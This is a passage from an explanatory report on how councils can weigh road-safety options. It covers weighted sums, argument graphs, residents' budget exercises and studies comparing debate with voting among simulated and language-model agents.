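| Distribution | The effects above, split by area, income or means of travel | No score |
| Feasibility | Whether staff, land and permits will be available | No score |
| Reversibility | Cost and time to restore the street | No score |
| Uncertainty | Gap between the worst and best plausible result | A list of outcomes, with probabilities if known |
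| Compatibility | Other actions that it rules out or depends on | Pairs of incompatible actions |

The first six rows are effects, and most of the numbers for them would come from a simulation, which has errors too. Distribution is about who gets those effects. Two schemes may save the same number of minutes, one for commuters passing through and the other for people who live beside the junction. The same question arises for costs. In *How to build a campfire?* (2026), researchers consulting residents of north-east Utrecht about replacing natural gas asked whether neighbourhoods should share the cost or each pay for its own change.

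It often works better to rule out infeasible proposals than to score every proposal on feasibility. *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, gives the example of an analyst who discards a proposal for more traffic police because the force could not recruit them. In *How do citizens prioritize the accessibility goals of the Dutch national government*, Mouter, Mulder and de Vries (2025) replaced the cost limit in a national consultation with a limit on "effort", because officials and stakeholders said that staff shortages held them back as much as the budget did.

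Uncertainty applies to every other row. The Amsterdam planners gave ranges for their projects. For example, a pedestrian tunnel might prevent between zero and two severe injuries a year. Reversibility matters more when such ranges are wide. A council can move a barrier back after a bad month, but it cannot do the same with a roundabout. Compatibility matters because people choose sets of actions. At the school, the drop-off lanes take up parking space, so their effect depends on whether the council also builds the car park.

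### From a value to something measurable

People usually argue about values such as safety, comfort or fairness, rather than attributes such as "households that traffic noise disturbs", and they may mean different things by the same word. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues treat a value as a way of ordering outcomes from worse to better. To get from a value to attributes, they split this ordering into narrower ones until each depends on a single attribute.

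One example is a house buyer who wants low costs, fun and comfort. Costs depend on the price, and fun, for this buyer, means a central neighbourhood. Comfort means quiet, which also depends on the neighbourhood, and size, which depends on floor area. A second buyer agrees that a house should be fun, but takes that to mean close to nature. The same attribute can also count both for and against a house. Of the three neighbourhoods in the example, downtown is the most central but the least quiet.

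At the school, safety might split into injuries at the gates and how safe the street feels. Recorded injuries would measure the first, and near misses or the share of pupils whose parents let them walk alone might measure the second. A parent and an engineer who both want safety could then find that they disagree about whether the second should count as part of it. Van der Weide and colleagues complain that earlier methods recorded only whether a change promotes a value, which leaves two people with nothing to discuss when they disagree about whether it does.

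Van der Weide and colleagues define a goal as a set of satisfactory levels of one attribute. For example, a buyer whose present house has 60 square metres might be satisfied with 60 or more. The researchers list several ways to justify such a level: it improves on the present situation, it beats doing nothing, it is better than others achieve, or someone has a duty to reach it. They leave open which to use. The choice has large effects in a system that counts goals. The mobility agent at the school treated grade C traffic as a pass and grade D as a fail, so if a council accepted a D, fewer streets would fail.

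### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to combine attributes is a weighted sum. For each option, multiply its score on each attribute by a weight and add the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

To add up the junction scores, we can leave out noise, which is equal for all three options, and express money as the share of the 1-million-euro budget left over. We still score each uncertain outcome by its worst case.

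| | Do nothing | Bridges | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short waits | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Traffic flow | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Air pollution | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtotal without money | −2.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of budget left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Total if money weighs 1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 2.32 |
| Total if money weighs 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Total if money weighs 6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.92 |

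With equal weights, the package of five actions scores highest by a wide margin. Raising the weight on money helps the option of doing nothing the most. That option ties with the package when money weighs five times as much as each of the other goals, and leads when money weighs more than that. The bridges never lead, because they overtake the package only when money weighs more than about 8.4 times as much, and by then doing nothing is far ahead of both. Even if every child used the bridges, and the bridges therefore scored 1 for accidents, they would not lead at any weight on money.

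The threshold is easier to judge in euros. Compared with doing nothing, the package gains 4.4 points on the other goals and costs 880,000 euros, or 200,000 euros a point. A council willing to pay more than that for each point should choose the package. But 2.4 of those points come from drivers' delay, which is counted twice, as waits and as flow. If the council averaged these two rows into one, the threshold would fall from 5 to about 3.6.

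Weights also make sense only in relation to the units being weighted. If a clerk entered the money left in units of 100,000 euros, doing nothing would score 10 on money, the bridges 5 and the package 1.2. With "equal" weights the totals would be 7.8, 4.0 and 3.4, so doing nothing would come first. Asking residents how important money is, without saying how much money, will not produce a weight that suits either table.

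In a weighted sum, a gain on one attribute can also offset a loss on any other. The smaller package described earlier, without the crosswalk lights and safety campaign, would not reduce accidents but would leave 450,000 euros in the budget. If its other scores stay the same, it beats both the full package and doing nothing when money weighs between about 3 and 6.2 times as much as each other goal. The council would then spend over half a million euros without making the gates safer. To rule out the smaller package, the council would have to give accidents more than about a third of the weight of money.

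### A matrix or a graph of arguments

Engineers often use a coarser kind of weighted sum, the decision matrix. Each cell holds a plus, a minus or a zero, and an option's total is the weight of its pluses minus the weight of its minuses. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, in *Comparing and integrating argumentation-based with matrix-based decision support in Arg&Dec*, compared this method with a graph of arguments for and against each option. Their web application, Arg&Dec, converts one into the other.

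People give each argument in the graph a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone counts its attackers and supporters. Options that come from a matrix start at 0.5. The calculation has three steps.

1. Multiply the base score by (1 − strength) for each attacker. This gives a lowered score.
2. Multiply the gap between the base score and 1 by (1 − strength) for each supporter, and subtract the result from 1. This gives a raised score.
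3. If there are both attackers and supporters, average the two scores. If there is only one kind, use that score alone.

Suppose one option has a single supporter of strength 0.6. Its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A rival has a supporter of strength 0.9 and an attacker of strength 0.2, so its raised score is 0.95, its lowered score is 0.4, and the average is 0.675. The first option ranks higher under the graph method, but the rival ranks higher in the matrix, where it scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the first option scores 0.6.

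The difference arises because the graph method gives a higher score to an option that has no objections. That is reasonable if people have looked hard for objections, but an option can also get the higher score because the residents who would object are absent from the discussion.

The graph method also favours one strong reason over several middling ones. When each option has one attacker of strength 0.5, an option with supporters of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.6025, while an option with two supporters of 0.5 scores 0.5625. The matrix scores the two options equally. Aurisicchio and colleagues think the right amount of compensation depends on the subject and the people deciding, and they do not call either result correct. They also think that seeing two rankings may warn users that neither is fully reliable.

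Their comparison of the two structures is more useful for a council than the arithmetic. A matrix has a cell for every option under every criterion, so gaps are easy to spot. But it doesn't show the reasons for an entry, and a zero may mean average, irrelevant or unknown. In the junction scores, for example, the bridges' zero for air pollution means only that no expert assessed it. A graph can record an objection, a reply and a reply to that reply, as in the dispute over whether children would use the bridges, but it doesn't show where arguments are missing. Aurisicchio and colleagues suggest converting a graph into a matrix to find the gaps, and a matrix into a graph to add the reasons.

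Recording effects only as pluses and minuses also discards their size. All three options at the junction stay within the budget, so each would get a plus for money. The package would then lead whatever the weights, and the switch at a weight of five would disappear. Aurisicchio and colleagues report only a preliminary test, in which engineering design experts at Imperial College London modelled several cases and liked being able to compare methods. The test did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

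Both methods need somebody to supply the weights. *Steering Smart Mobility Through Public Values* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre SMIT, reports interviews in which some groups put efficiency and innovation first, while others prioritised accessibility, safety or sustainability. It warns that if authorities leave these priorities unstated, efficiency or commercial aims may take priority by default.

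### Residents divide a budget

Cost-benefit analysis uses prices as weights. Analysts infer them from private choices, such as what drivers would pay for a faster route or what buyers pay for a house on a quiet street. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) object that these choices may not reflect what people want from public policy. In their alternative, participatory value evaluation, residents choose among projects as a policymaker would, given the effects of each project and a budget too small for all of them.

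The Amsterdam study compared the two methods on 16 projects that the regional transport authority was considering: four for cars, four for safety, five for cycling and three for public transport. Together the projects would cost 386.5 million euros, but residents had 100 million to spend. Between June 2017 and March 2018, 2,498 people completed the exercise. Participants could leave money for the following year or hand their choice to an expert, as about 15% did. In two of the four rounds they could also raise or lower taxes. Afterwards they wrote down their reasons.

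For the cost-benefit analysis, Mouter and colleagues used standard Dutch prices: 9 euros for an hour of travel time, 2.6 million for a death and 0.3 million for a severe injury. A flyover on the A10 motorway, for example, would save 70,000 travellers three minutes each on a working day. That time is worth 7.56 million euros over a year of 240 working days, or 149.4 million over 50 years with future benefits discounted at 4.5% a year. The flyover would cost 40 million and came first in the cost-benefit ranking. The table shows the top eight projects in that ranking and how they ranked by residents' choices.

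| Project | Cost (million euros) | Cost-benefit rank | Residents' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyover on the A10 | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| Extension of the Mac Gillavrylaan | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Faster road connection in Zaandam | 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Extra lane on the Bovenkerkerweg | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Five more police officers for traffic | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Car tunnel at the Vondelpark entrance | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | 3 | 7 | 2 |
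| Traffic lessons for children | 50 | 8 | 3 |

The four car projects rank highest in the cost-benefit analysis, while the four safety projects rank highest among residents. Within the budget, the residents' best combination is the two tunnels, the traffic lessons and a bridge for cyclists and pedestrians. The study's cost-benefit figures for this combination add up to a net value of about 121 million euros, compared with 419 million for the best combination by cost-benefit analysis. People who trust the prices used in the analysis will see the difference of almost 300 million as a loss, while those who think the prices are wrong for public decisions will see it as a measure of how much the prices distort the choice.

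The two methods differ mostly in how they value time. Their estimates of how many severe injuries are as bad as one death are nearly the same, at 8.3 from the residents' choices and 8.7 from the standard prices. But at the standard prices, preventing one death a year is worth as much as saving 72,000 minutes every working day. The residents' choices imply 3.3 million minutes, about 45 times as many, though this figure is very rough because the study could not distinguish the effect of extra minutes saved from zero.

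The written reasons explain some of the gap. Supporters of the tunnel at the Vondelpark mentioned near misses and the stress of a chaotic crossing, which accident statistics leave out. In Ilpendam, residents described pedestrians running through a red light to catch the bus, which the planners had not known about. Supporters of the extra police officers cited the need to enforce rules more often than safety. For one cycle route, 23% of the reasons concerned safety, although participants had been told that the route would not affect it. These participants may know the road better than the planners, or they may have credited a project they liked with a benefit it lacks. The study does not show which.

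It also has weaknesses as a guide to what the region wants. Only 26% of the people recruited completed it, and men, older people and those with higher incomes were overrepresented. The ranking uses the estimated probability that each project improves welfare, which ranges only from 56% for the Vondelpark tunnel to 31% for a new bus connection. The tunnel and the traffic lessons together used up 90 million euros, so people who chose both revealed little about their views on the other 14 projects. Mouter and colleagues describe the evidence as indicative.

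The residents set the weights, but the authority chose which projects and effects they saw. The analysis counted every resident equally, whether or not they would ever use the road. Using the same data, Volberda found in *Analyzing citizens' views on new spatial-infrastructure projects* that people tend to favour projects near them. For instance, 28% of participants from the Purmerend area chose only projects there. Reweighting the sample by area only swapped the top two combinations.

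Later uses of the method have moved from projects to broader aims. In the 2025 national study, 6,784 people said which of 14 transport goals deserved more or less attention from the government. They gave priority to easy access to important facilities, affordable travel and access for people with disabilities, and put shorter travel times among the goals that deserved relatively little attention. Officials and stakeholders had found an early draft of the list too narrow, so the researchers added goals such as shorter travel times and less travel. They added safety only after senior officials commented. The researchers ran the survey with a representative sample and also as an open consultation, because a sample excludes people who want a say and an open survey attracts an unrepresentative group.

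de Vries and colleagues instead asked people around Amsterdam to trade nine social effects against a tax rise. Here too, participants placed a high value on reaching key facilities within 15 minutes and a relatively low one on preventing delays. Winnips (2024), in slides on an experiment of the same kind, explains that each participant weighed at most five effects, to keep the task understandable. Even so, such exercises lose people. In Gouda, a quarter of participants dropped out and people with practical education were underrepresented, according to the thesis *The Participatory Value Evaluation Method in Urban Mobility*, although it judged the method better than the alternatives at making participants feel heard.

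An average can also hide groups that want opposite things. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses value rankings from 876 participants in a Dutch consultation on energy and sorts people into groups, each around a ranking its members can agree on. A municipality could then offer different policies in different areas. That may work for solar panels, but everyone who uses a junction has to share it, so the council would mainly use the groups to identify who will be disappointed by its decision.

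### Arguing from values

Researchers at the University of Liverpool developed a method that starts with people's reasons and requires a ranking of values only at the end. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives a standard five-part form for an argument about what to do. The bridges at the school serve as the example here.

- Circumstances: children cross Street A between cars.
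- Action: build a bridge.
- Result: children cross above the traffic.
- Goal: fewer accidents.
- Value: safety.

An argument in this form holds only provisionally. Opponents can test it with 16 critical questions, to which the researchers later added a seventeenth. Some concern facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated result. Others concern whether the action is possible, whether the goal serves the value, whether there are side effects, and whether the value is legitimate. The seventeenth is whether other people might act in a way that leads to a different result. The objection that children in a hurry would avoid the bridge fits this question well.

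Separating the result, the goal and the value makes it easier to see alternatives that are easy to miss when all three are called a "goal". In an example from the 2006 paper, someone in Liverpool plans to catch a train to London to say goodbye to a friend leaving for Australia. If the point is to be in London, they could drive. If it is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport. If it is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough. At the school, an underpass would give nearly the same result as the bridge. If the goal is fewer accidents, the council could slow the cars instead.

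Once objections have been raised, someone has to decide which succeed. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, attach a value to each argument in a Dung-style graph and add a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An attack fails only for audiences that rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Arguments about facts get the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so nobody can dismiss a fact by preferring another value. After the failed attacks are removed, the graph is evaluated like any other Dung-style graph.

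The Liverpool researchers applied this to a British debate about how to reduce road deaths, and built the model in stages, as if from responses to a government consultation. It began with speed cameras as a way to save lives. Some then doubted that slower driving would reduce deaths, so the model had to allow for both possibilities. Others proposed educating drivers, which would save lives but exceed the budget. Civil liberties groups objected that cameras intrude on privacy. The final version has four values: life, budget, freedom and compliance with the law.

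The researchers first settle the facts by assuming that cameras would make drivers slow down and that slower driving would prevent deaths. This leaves four main arguments.

- Install cameras, to protect life.
- Educate drivers, to protect life.
- Do not install cameras, to protect freedom.
- Do not educate drivers, to protect the budget.

There are also two weaker arguments: that cameras would promote compliance, and that education would. Two audiences who agree on every fact can now reach different decisions.

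| Ranking of values | Objection to cameras | Objection to education | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Fails, because life outranks freedom | Succeeds, because budget outranks life | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Succeeds, because freedom outranks life | Succeeds, because budget outranks life | Do neither |

For the first audience, the privacy objection doesn't stop the cameras, but nobody has refuted it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon keep it in the result as an undefeated but "ineffective" argument. This leaves a record of what is sacrificed, whereas a weighted sum would include the objection only as part of a total.

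The facts can also change the reason for a decision without changing the decision. If drivers kept speeding, the first audience would still install cameras, because the fines would bring in money. A council that announced only its decision to install cameras would conceal whether it expected to save lives or collect fines.

Both Liverpool accounts also say that an audience that ranks freedom first, then budget, life and compliance, would educate drivers. This conflicts with their own rule, since the budget objection would defeat education for anyone who puts budget above life and compliance. To reach the result they describe, the audience must rank life above budget, as in the order freedom, life, budget, compliance.

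The four values can be ranked in 24 ways, and no option is right under all of them. With the same facts, the rule gives cameras for four rankings, education for four and neither for another four. The other twelve rankings put life or compliance first. Under these, cameras and education both survive their objections, and the ranking cannot separate them because both serve the top value. When life comes first, the Liverpool researchers lean towards education, which leaves privacy intact.

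The type of dialogue determines whose ranking should count. In persuasion, it should be that of the person being persuaded. In deliberation, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say, no party can dictate the ranking, and part of the task is to find one that everyone can accept. Their rule does not produce such a ranking, but it can show people which pair of values they need to discuss. For the two audiences above, the only such pair is life and freedom. Parmenides, a consultation tool based on the scheme, addresses the same need by letting members of the public say which part of a proposal they reject. An official can then distinguish people who doubt that cameras work from people who object to them even if they do.

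### How much more important?

Ranking life above freedom shows which matters more, but not by how much. In the speed-camera model, each change promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. An audience that ranks freedom above life would reject a single camera even if it saved a hundred lives. Van der Weide and colleagues admit the same problem in their own method. If a buyer ranks costs above a central location, a suburban house that is one dollar cheaper beats one downtown. They call such results "weird" and suggest adding distances between levels of an attribute.

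The camera model takes some account of degree, because it uses the statements that there are more road deaths than there should be and that cameras intrude excessively on privacy. Whoever writes the model must therefore decide how many deaths are too many and how much intrusion is excessive. They make these judgements earlier, when fewer people are likely to be watching. A critic can still challenge them with the question about circumstances, provided that the consultation publishes the definitions.

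The number of deaths and severe injuries that a project would prevent affected the choices of residents around Amsterdam, and a bare ranking would lose that information. For travel time, noise and felled trees, the study found no clear effect of the amount. Perhaps people cared whether a project saved time, but not how much, which a model with only "promotes" and "demotes" would capture well. The experiment may also have been too imprecise to detect the effect, since each person made a single choice and the projects varied in many other ways.

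Numerical weights are also flawed, because enough small gains will always outweigh a large loss. At the Dutch prices, saving 72,000 drivers a minute each per day offsets one death a year. Some people who put safety first would refuse that trade at any price, and asking them for a weight forces them to accept it at some price. Others would accept it if a death were priced higher. Organisers of a consultation who ask only for a ranking cannot tell these two groups apart.

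A council can combine the approaches by using the ranking to set a limit and weights to decide the rest. At the school, it could first discard every option that leaves accidents at their present level. That removes doing nothing and the cheaper package without crosswalk lights. Of the remaining options, the full package scores highest until the weight on money is about 8.4 times the weight on each other goal, and above that the bridges score highest. The bridges could never win in the plain weighted sum, because whenever the weight on money was high enough to put them ahead of the full package, doing nothing scored higher still.

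## Tests of whether arguing beats voting among software agents

Exchanging arguments takes time, and a council could instead just count everyone's preferences. Researchers have mostly compared arguing and voting with software agents, because a computer can run thousands of simulated meetings and they know what every participant knows and wants. In the earliest tests, agents that argued did much better than agents that didn't, but the agents that didn't argue used a method weaker than a real vote. In recent tests with language models, a plain vote often did at least as well as a debate.

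### Agreement without shared priorities

The first of these tests used a dialogue system for two agents, which Black and Atkinson describe in *Agreeing what to do*. The agents share a goal, such as a safer school gate, but each has its own arguments and its own private ranking of values. The arguments appeal to values, as in the speed-camera debate. An action is "agreeable" to an agent if at least one argument for it survives under that agent's ranking, given everything the agent knows and has heard so far. On its turn, an agent makes the first of these moves that it can:

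1. Agree to an action that the other agent has proposed, if the action is agreeable.
2. Give an argument for an agreeable action.
3. Give an argument against an action that isn't agreeable.
4. Pass.

The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive turns, and fails when both pass in consecutive turns.

Suppose one agent acts for the parent on Mill Lane and another for the shopkeeper. The parent's agent ranks emergency access first, then safety, then trade. The shopkeeper's agent ranks trade first, then emergency access, then safety. The parent's agent proposes closing the lane for safety. The shopkeeper's agent proposes traffic lights, which would let customers keep driving in. The parent's agent still prefers closure but has nothing to add, so it passes. The shopkeeper's agent then objects that a closed lane would hold up fire engines. Because the parent's agent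 ranks emergency access above safety, this objection defeats the case for closure, which was the only argument against the lights. Both agents now agree to the lights, and neither has revealed its ranking.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon described deliberation as partly a search for a ranking that everyone can accept. This system does not use one, which would suit people who are willing to give reasons but not to bargain over their priorities. However, an agent objects only to actions that it rejects itself, so it can agree to an action without mentioning a drawback that matters only to the other side. The system also assumes that the agents have already settled any disputes about facts.

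### Simulated agents that argue, and agents that don't

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) ran what they believed was the first simulation of such a system. A program generated random arguments for and against up to ten actions, based on up to ten values. It gave half the arguments to each agent, along with a random ranking of the values. They ran 1,000 dialogues for every combination of settings, 1.8 million in all.

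Black and Bentley compared the dialogues with "consensus forming", in which the agents exchange no arguments. Each agent lists the actions agreeable to it at the start, and the procedure picks an action on both lists. To measure quality, they pooled the two agents' arguments and worked out which actions each agent would accept if it knew them all. An outcome scored 3 if both agents would accept it, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. Failing to agree scored 0. If several actions were on both lists, consensus forming got the score of the worst one.

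Consensus forming failed more than half the time, whereas up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement. Consensus forming scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. When the agents agreed, those that had argued were more likely to have chosen something both would accept with full information.

The dialogue's advantage shrank when there were only two actions to choose from, and the two methods then tied more often than the dialogue won. This evidence for arguing is therefore weakest for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to close Mill Lane. The gap in average scores was also smaller when the agents held 75% of all possible arguments than when they held 25% or 50%. Above about 80%, most agreements reached by either method were ones that neither agent would accept with full information. Dialogues also took much longer as the number of arguments grew.

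The simulation provides little evidence about voting, because consensus forming can end without a choice, while a vote nearly always produces a winner. The scoring also favours agreement for its own sake. Whenever consensus forming failed, any agreement scored higher, even one that both agents would reject if they knew everything. In such a case, a council might do better to leave the street alone. Black and Bentley left a comparison with proper voting methods to later work, and they didn't know whether their random arguments resembled real ones.

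Murphy, Black and Luck (2016), in *Arguing from similar positions*, ran about 5.5 million dialogues with the same system and varied how many arguments the two agents shared at the start. Agents that shared more arguments agreed less often. With ten actions and ten values, the correlation between overlap and success was −0.96. An argument that is new to an agent can change which actions it finds agreeable, and the dialogue succeeds as soon as both agents find the same action agreeable. Agents that know exactly the same arguments cannot change each other's views in this way. A high rate of agreement is therefore a doubtful sign of quality, because one more argument might have undone the agreement.

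Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benfits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, used more elaborate arguments, in which an agent can attack a premise, a conclusion or the step between them. Across 1,000 generated scenarios, the outcome was worth about 10 points in total to agents that argued, and about 5 to agents that could only propose and reject options. Arguing took about 26 moves, compared with 14 without it.

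Much of this gain came from avoiding deadlock. The agents that couldn't argue often rejected every proposal, an outcome worth nothing to anyone. Kok and colleagues also tried agents that proposed every option they knew and rejected none, and these did about as well as the agents that argued. In this test, arguing seems to have helped by stopping agents from rejecting too many proposals, not by picking out the better ones. Kok and colleagues reply that the arguments still leave useful information, such as which proposals were clearly wrong. A council that has to give reasons for its decision would want this information.

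### Language models rate what matters at a clinic

In these simulations, an agent changes its position only when one argument defeats another under fixed rules. Agents built on language models don't follow such rules, and may change an answer just because others gave a different one. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a problem much like setting the weights for a road scheme.

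Three agents represented the intake staff, the care provider and the scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then used a sum of the three times, weighted by these ratings, to choose an appointment schedule.

To test whether the agents noticed what was happening at the clinic, the researchers wrote ten descriptions of it and made altered versions of each. One version added 25 to 40 minutes to the average wait. Another set the clock up to two hours later and added 35 to 55 minutes to the expected overtime. The ratings for waiting and overtime should have risen, and at first they did. The researchers then used one of three methods to revise the ratings over three rounds. In the numerical method, the agents saw each other's ratings. In the argumentative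 method, they also exchanged one-sentence justifications and objections. The third method used a formula instead of a language model to move each rating 35% of the way towards the group average in every round.

| | Before | Numerical | Argumentative | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rating for waiting when waits are longer | 0.587 | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.587 |
| Rise in the rating for overtime when overtime is higher | 2.513 | 0.980 | 1.273 | 2.513 |
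| Clear role differences, out of 12 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Reversed role differences, out of 12 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows give averages over the three agents. In these rows, the values for the averaging method follow from its formula, which never changes the group's average. The last two rows show whether each agent gave its own role's concern a larger share of the weight than the other agents did. For example, the intake agent should give the most weight to waiting. The 12 cases come from three agents under four conditions, one of which had no description of the clinic.

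After exchanging ratings or arguments, the agents responded at most about half as strongly to longer waits or more overtime, probably because they were responding to each other instead of to the clinic. In the second and third rounds of the argumentative method, 95.56% of valid turns cited another agent's argument. When waits were long, only 9.38% of turns cited the average wait, the one figure that the researchers had changed. When overtime was high, 13.53% cited the expected overtime. The agents received the description of the clinic again in every round. The written arguments can't be the whole cause, because seeing each other's ratings had much the same effect.

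The agents didn't move towards a compromise either. When overtime was high, their weights ended up about twice as far apart as they had started, although most agents no longer clearly favoured their own role's concern. If software agents representing the parent and the shopkeeper behaved like this, they would still disagree after the discussion, but their disagreement would no longer reflect the one between the two people.

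Boresta and colleagues used a small model (Qwen3.5-4B). They didn't ask real patients or staff for ratings, so the experiment shows that the agents became less consistent with their roles and circumstances, but it doesn't show that their first ratings were right.

A second experiment suggests that votes by such agents can also be unreliable. Two larger models from the same family chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The plans differed in waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. On the test pairs, the 9-billion-parameter model chose the plan listed first 85% to 90% of the time, depending on its role. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 69% to 82% of the time. The smaller model sometimes chose a plan that was worse on both counts, but only when the better plan was listed second.

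### When debate adds nothing to a vote

The clinic study couldn't measure accuracy because the weight for waiting time has no known correct value. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used seven sets of questions with known answers. Five copies of a language model first answered independently. The researchers compared a vote on these first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate, in which the copies read each other's answers and revised their own.

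| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Most of the benefit of using five agents therefore came without any debate. The pattern was the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. But for the smaller Qwen model, voting's lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. Over the other six sets of questions, voting scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting scored higher on six of the seven sets.

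The seventh set is the closest to what a stand-in for a resident would have to do, because the task is to pick which of two replies people preferred. Every method scored between 44% and 54% on it, about the same as chance.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate that works like an urn. Suppose each agent has three green balls for the right answer and two red balls for a wrong one, and so answers correctly with probability 3/5. Five agents with identical urns announce their answers. Each agent then adds one ball to its urn for every answer announced, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected probability of a correct answer after one round is

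(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 3/5,

the same as before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale: it can move up or down, but its expected next value is always its present value. Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, and on average the gains and losses cancel out.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent because independent errors partly cancel. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 25 agents it is right about 85% of the time. Debate slightly weakens this effect, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. In the urn example, a vote taken after one round of debate is right only 66.7% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

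In the urn model, an agent adds a ball for every answer, whether the reason behind it is good or bad. The proof therefore applies only to agents that count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Choi and colleagues did get better results from debate when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but a real group needs a way to recognize the correct answers.

Later work looks for ways to do that. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the urn-like model alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate helps only if at least one agent proposes a correct answer and the final step checks the proposals instead of counting how many agents repeat each one. Without such a check, a majority can outvote a minority that is right.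 *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased positions during debates, and concludes that agents tend to give up correct judgements to conform.

### Agreeing because nobody knows enough

The questions in these tests have the same right answer for everyone, but people on a street may want different things even when they know all the facts. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates such groups, using agents that don't run on language models.

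Six agents form two camps of three and discuss options A, B and C. With full information, one camp would rank the options A, C, B and the other B, C, A. Each of the 90 arguments supports one option, and every agent starts with 15 of them, chosen at random. An agent prefers the option with the most support among the arguments it holds, weighted by its camp's interests. The agents pass arguments to each other until all six prefer the same option or agreement becomes impossible.

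The camps would disagree if they knew everything, so they can agree only while some agents are mistaken about their own interests. Stein and colleagues call this an ill-informed consensus. Each agent thinks it is getting its favourite option, whereas in a compromise people knowingly give something up.

Stein and colleagues compared two styles of arguing. "Advocates" tend to argue for the option they currently prefer. "Diplomats" do the same but avoid arguing for the option their listener likes least. The table shows how often each kind of group reached consensus in 1,000 simulated discussions.

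| | Interests differ slightly | Interests differ strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests differ only slightly, an agent's first preference depends mostly on which arguments it happens to receive. An option may start with more supporters by chance, and advocates then argue for it until everyone agrees. Diplomats can't persuade the last few agents, because they avoid arguing for the option those agents like least. When interests differ strongly, most agents know what they want from the start. Advocates stick to their positions, while diplomats keep arguing for option C until everyone believes it is best.

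Requiring a majority of four or five out of six instead of unanimity gave similar results, so a voting rule doesn't remove the problem. If the discussion continued until everyone had heard everything, the disagreement would return. Stein and colleagues accept that such agreements can still be useful in an emergency, when a decision based on partial knowledge may be better than none.

On Mill Lane, everyone might vote for a short morning closure because no one has yet checked when the shops receive their deliveries, and the shopkeepers would regret the decision within a week.

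### Combining argument with a vote

The earlier framework by Kok and colleagues suggests that a group could first use arguments to sort the proposals by how well they have withstood objections, and then use the participants' stated preferences to choose between them. None of these studies tested that combination with people, but each has a practical implication for groups of people and software agents.

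1. **Collect priorities before the discussion.** Everyone rates the attributes privately. If a software stand-in later changes its ratings, the organizers should look for a new fact that explains the change and otherwise keep the original ratings, as the clinic study suggests.
2. **Let proposals in easily.** In Kok's experiment, rejecting options early did more harm than having too many. The discussion should aim to add options and facts, especially when the question starts as a yes or no.
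3. **Ask supporters for drawbacks.** Black and Atkinson's agents keep quiet about the faults of actions they like. A rule that everyone must name the main objection to their own favourite would bring out some of what the others need to know.
4. **Check facts, and count priorities.** A majority of agents can't settle a dispute about traffic on Station Road, which needs another count. The group should save voting for disagreements about priorities.
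5. **Test an agreement before closing.** When everyone suddenly agrees, the moderator can ask who would lose most from the option and what that person hasn't yet been told. If the agreement doesn't survive the answer, the group can vote knowing that its members want different things.
6. **Don't give each copy of a model its own vote.** Five copies can cancel out each other's random slips, but a mistake built into the model will appear in most of their answers. If software votes at all, it should see each pair of options in both orders, and a choice that changes with the order shouldn't count.

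It also matters when participants see the running tally. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes showing language-model agents the previous round's majority answer before each new round, partly to help smaller models see where they disagree. If agents conform as readily as these experiments suggest, the tally could strengthen whichever answer was ahead. In a group that includes people, the moderator would do better to hide the tally until the arguments are finished.

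## Software that proposes and simulates road changes

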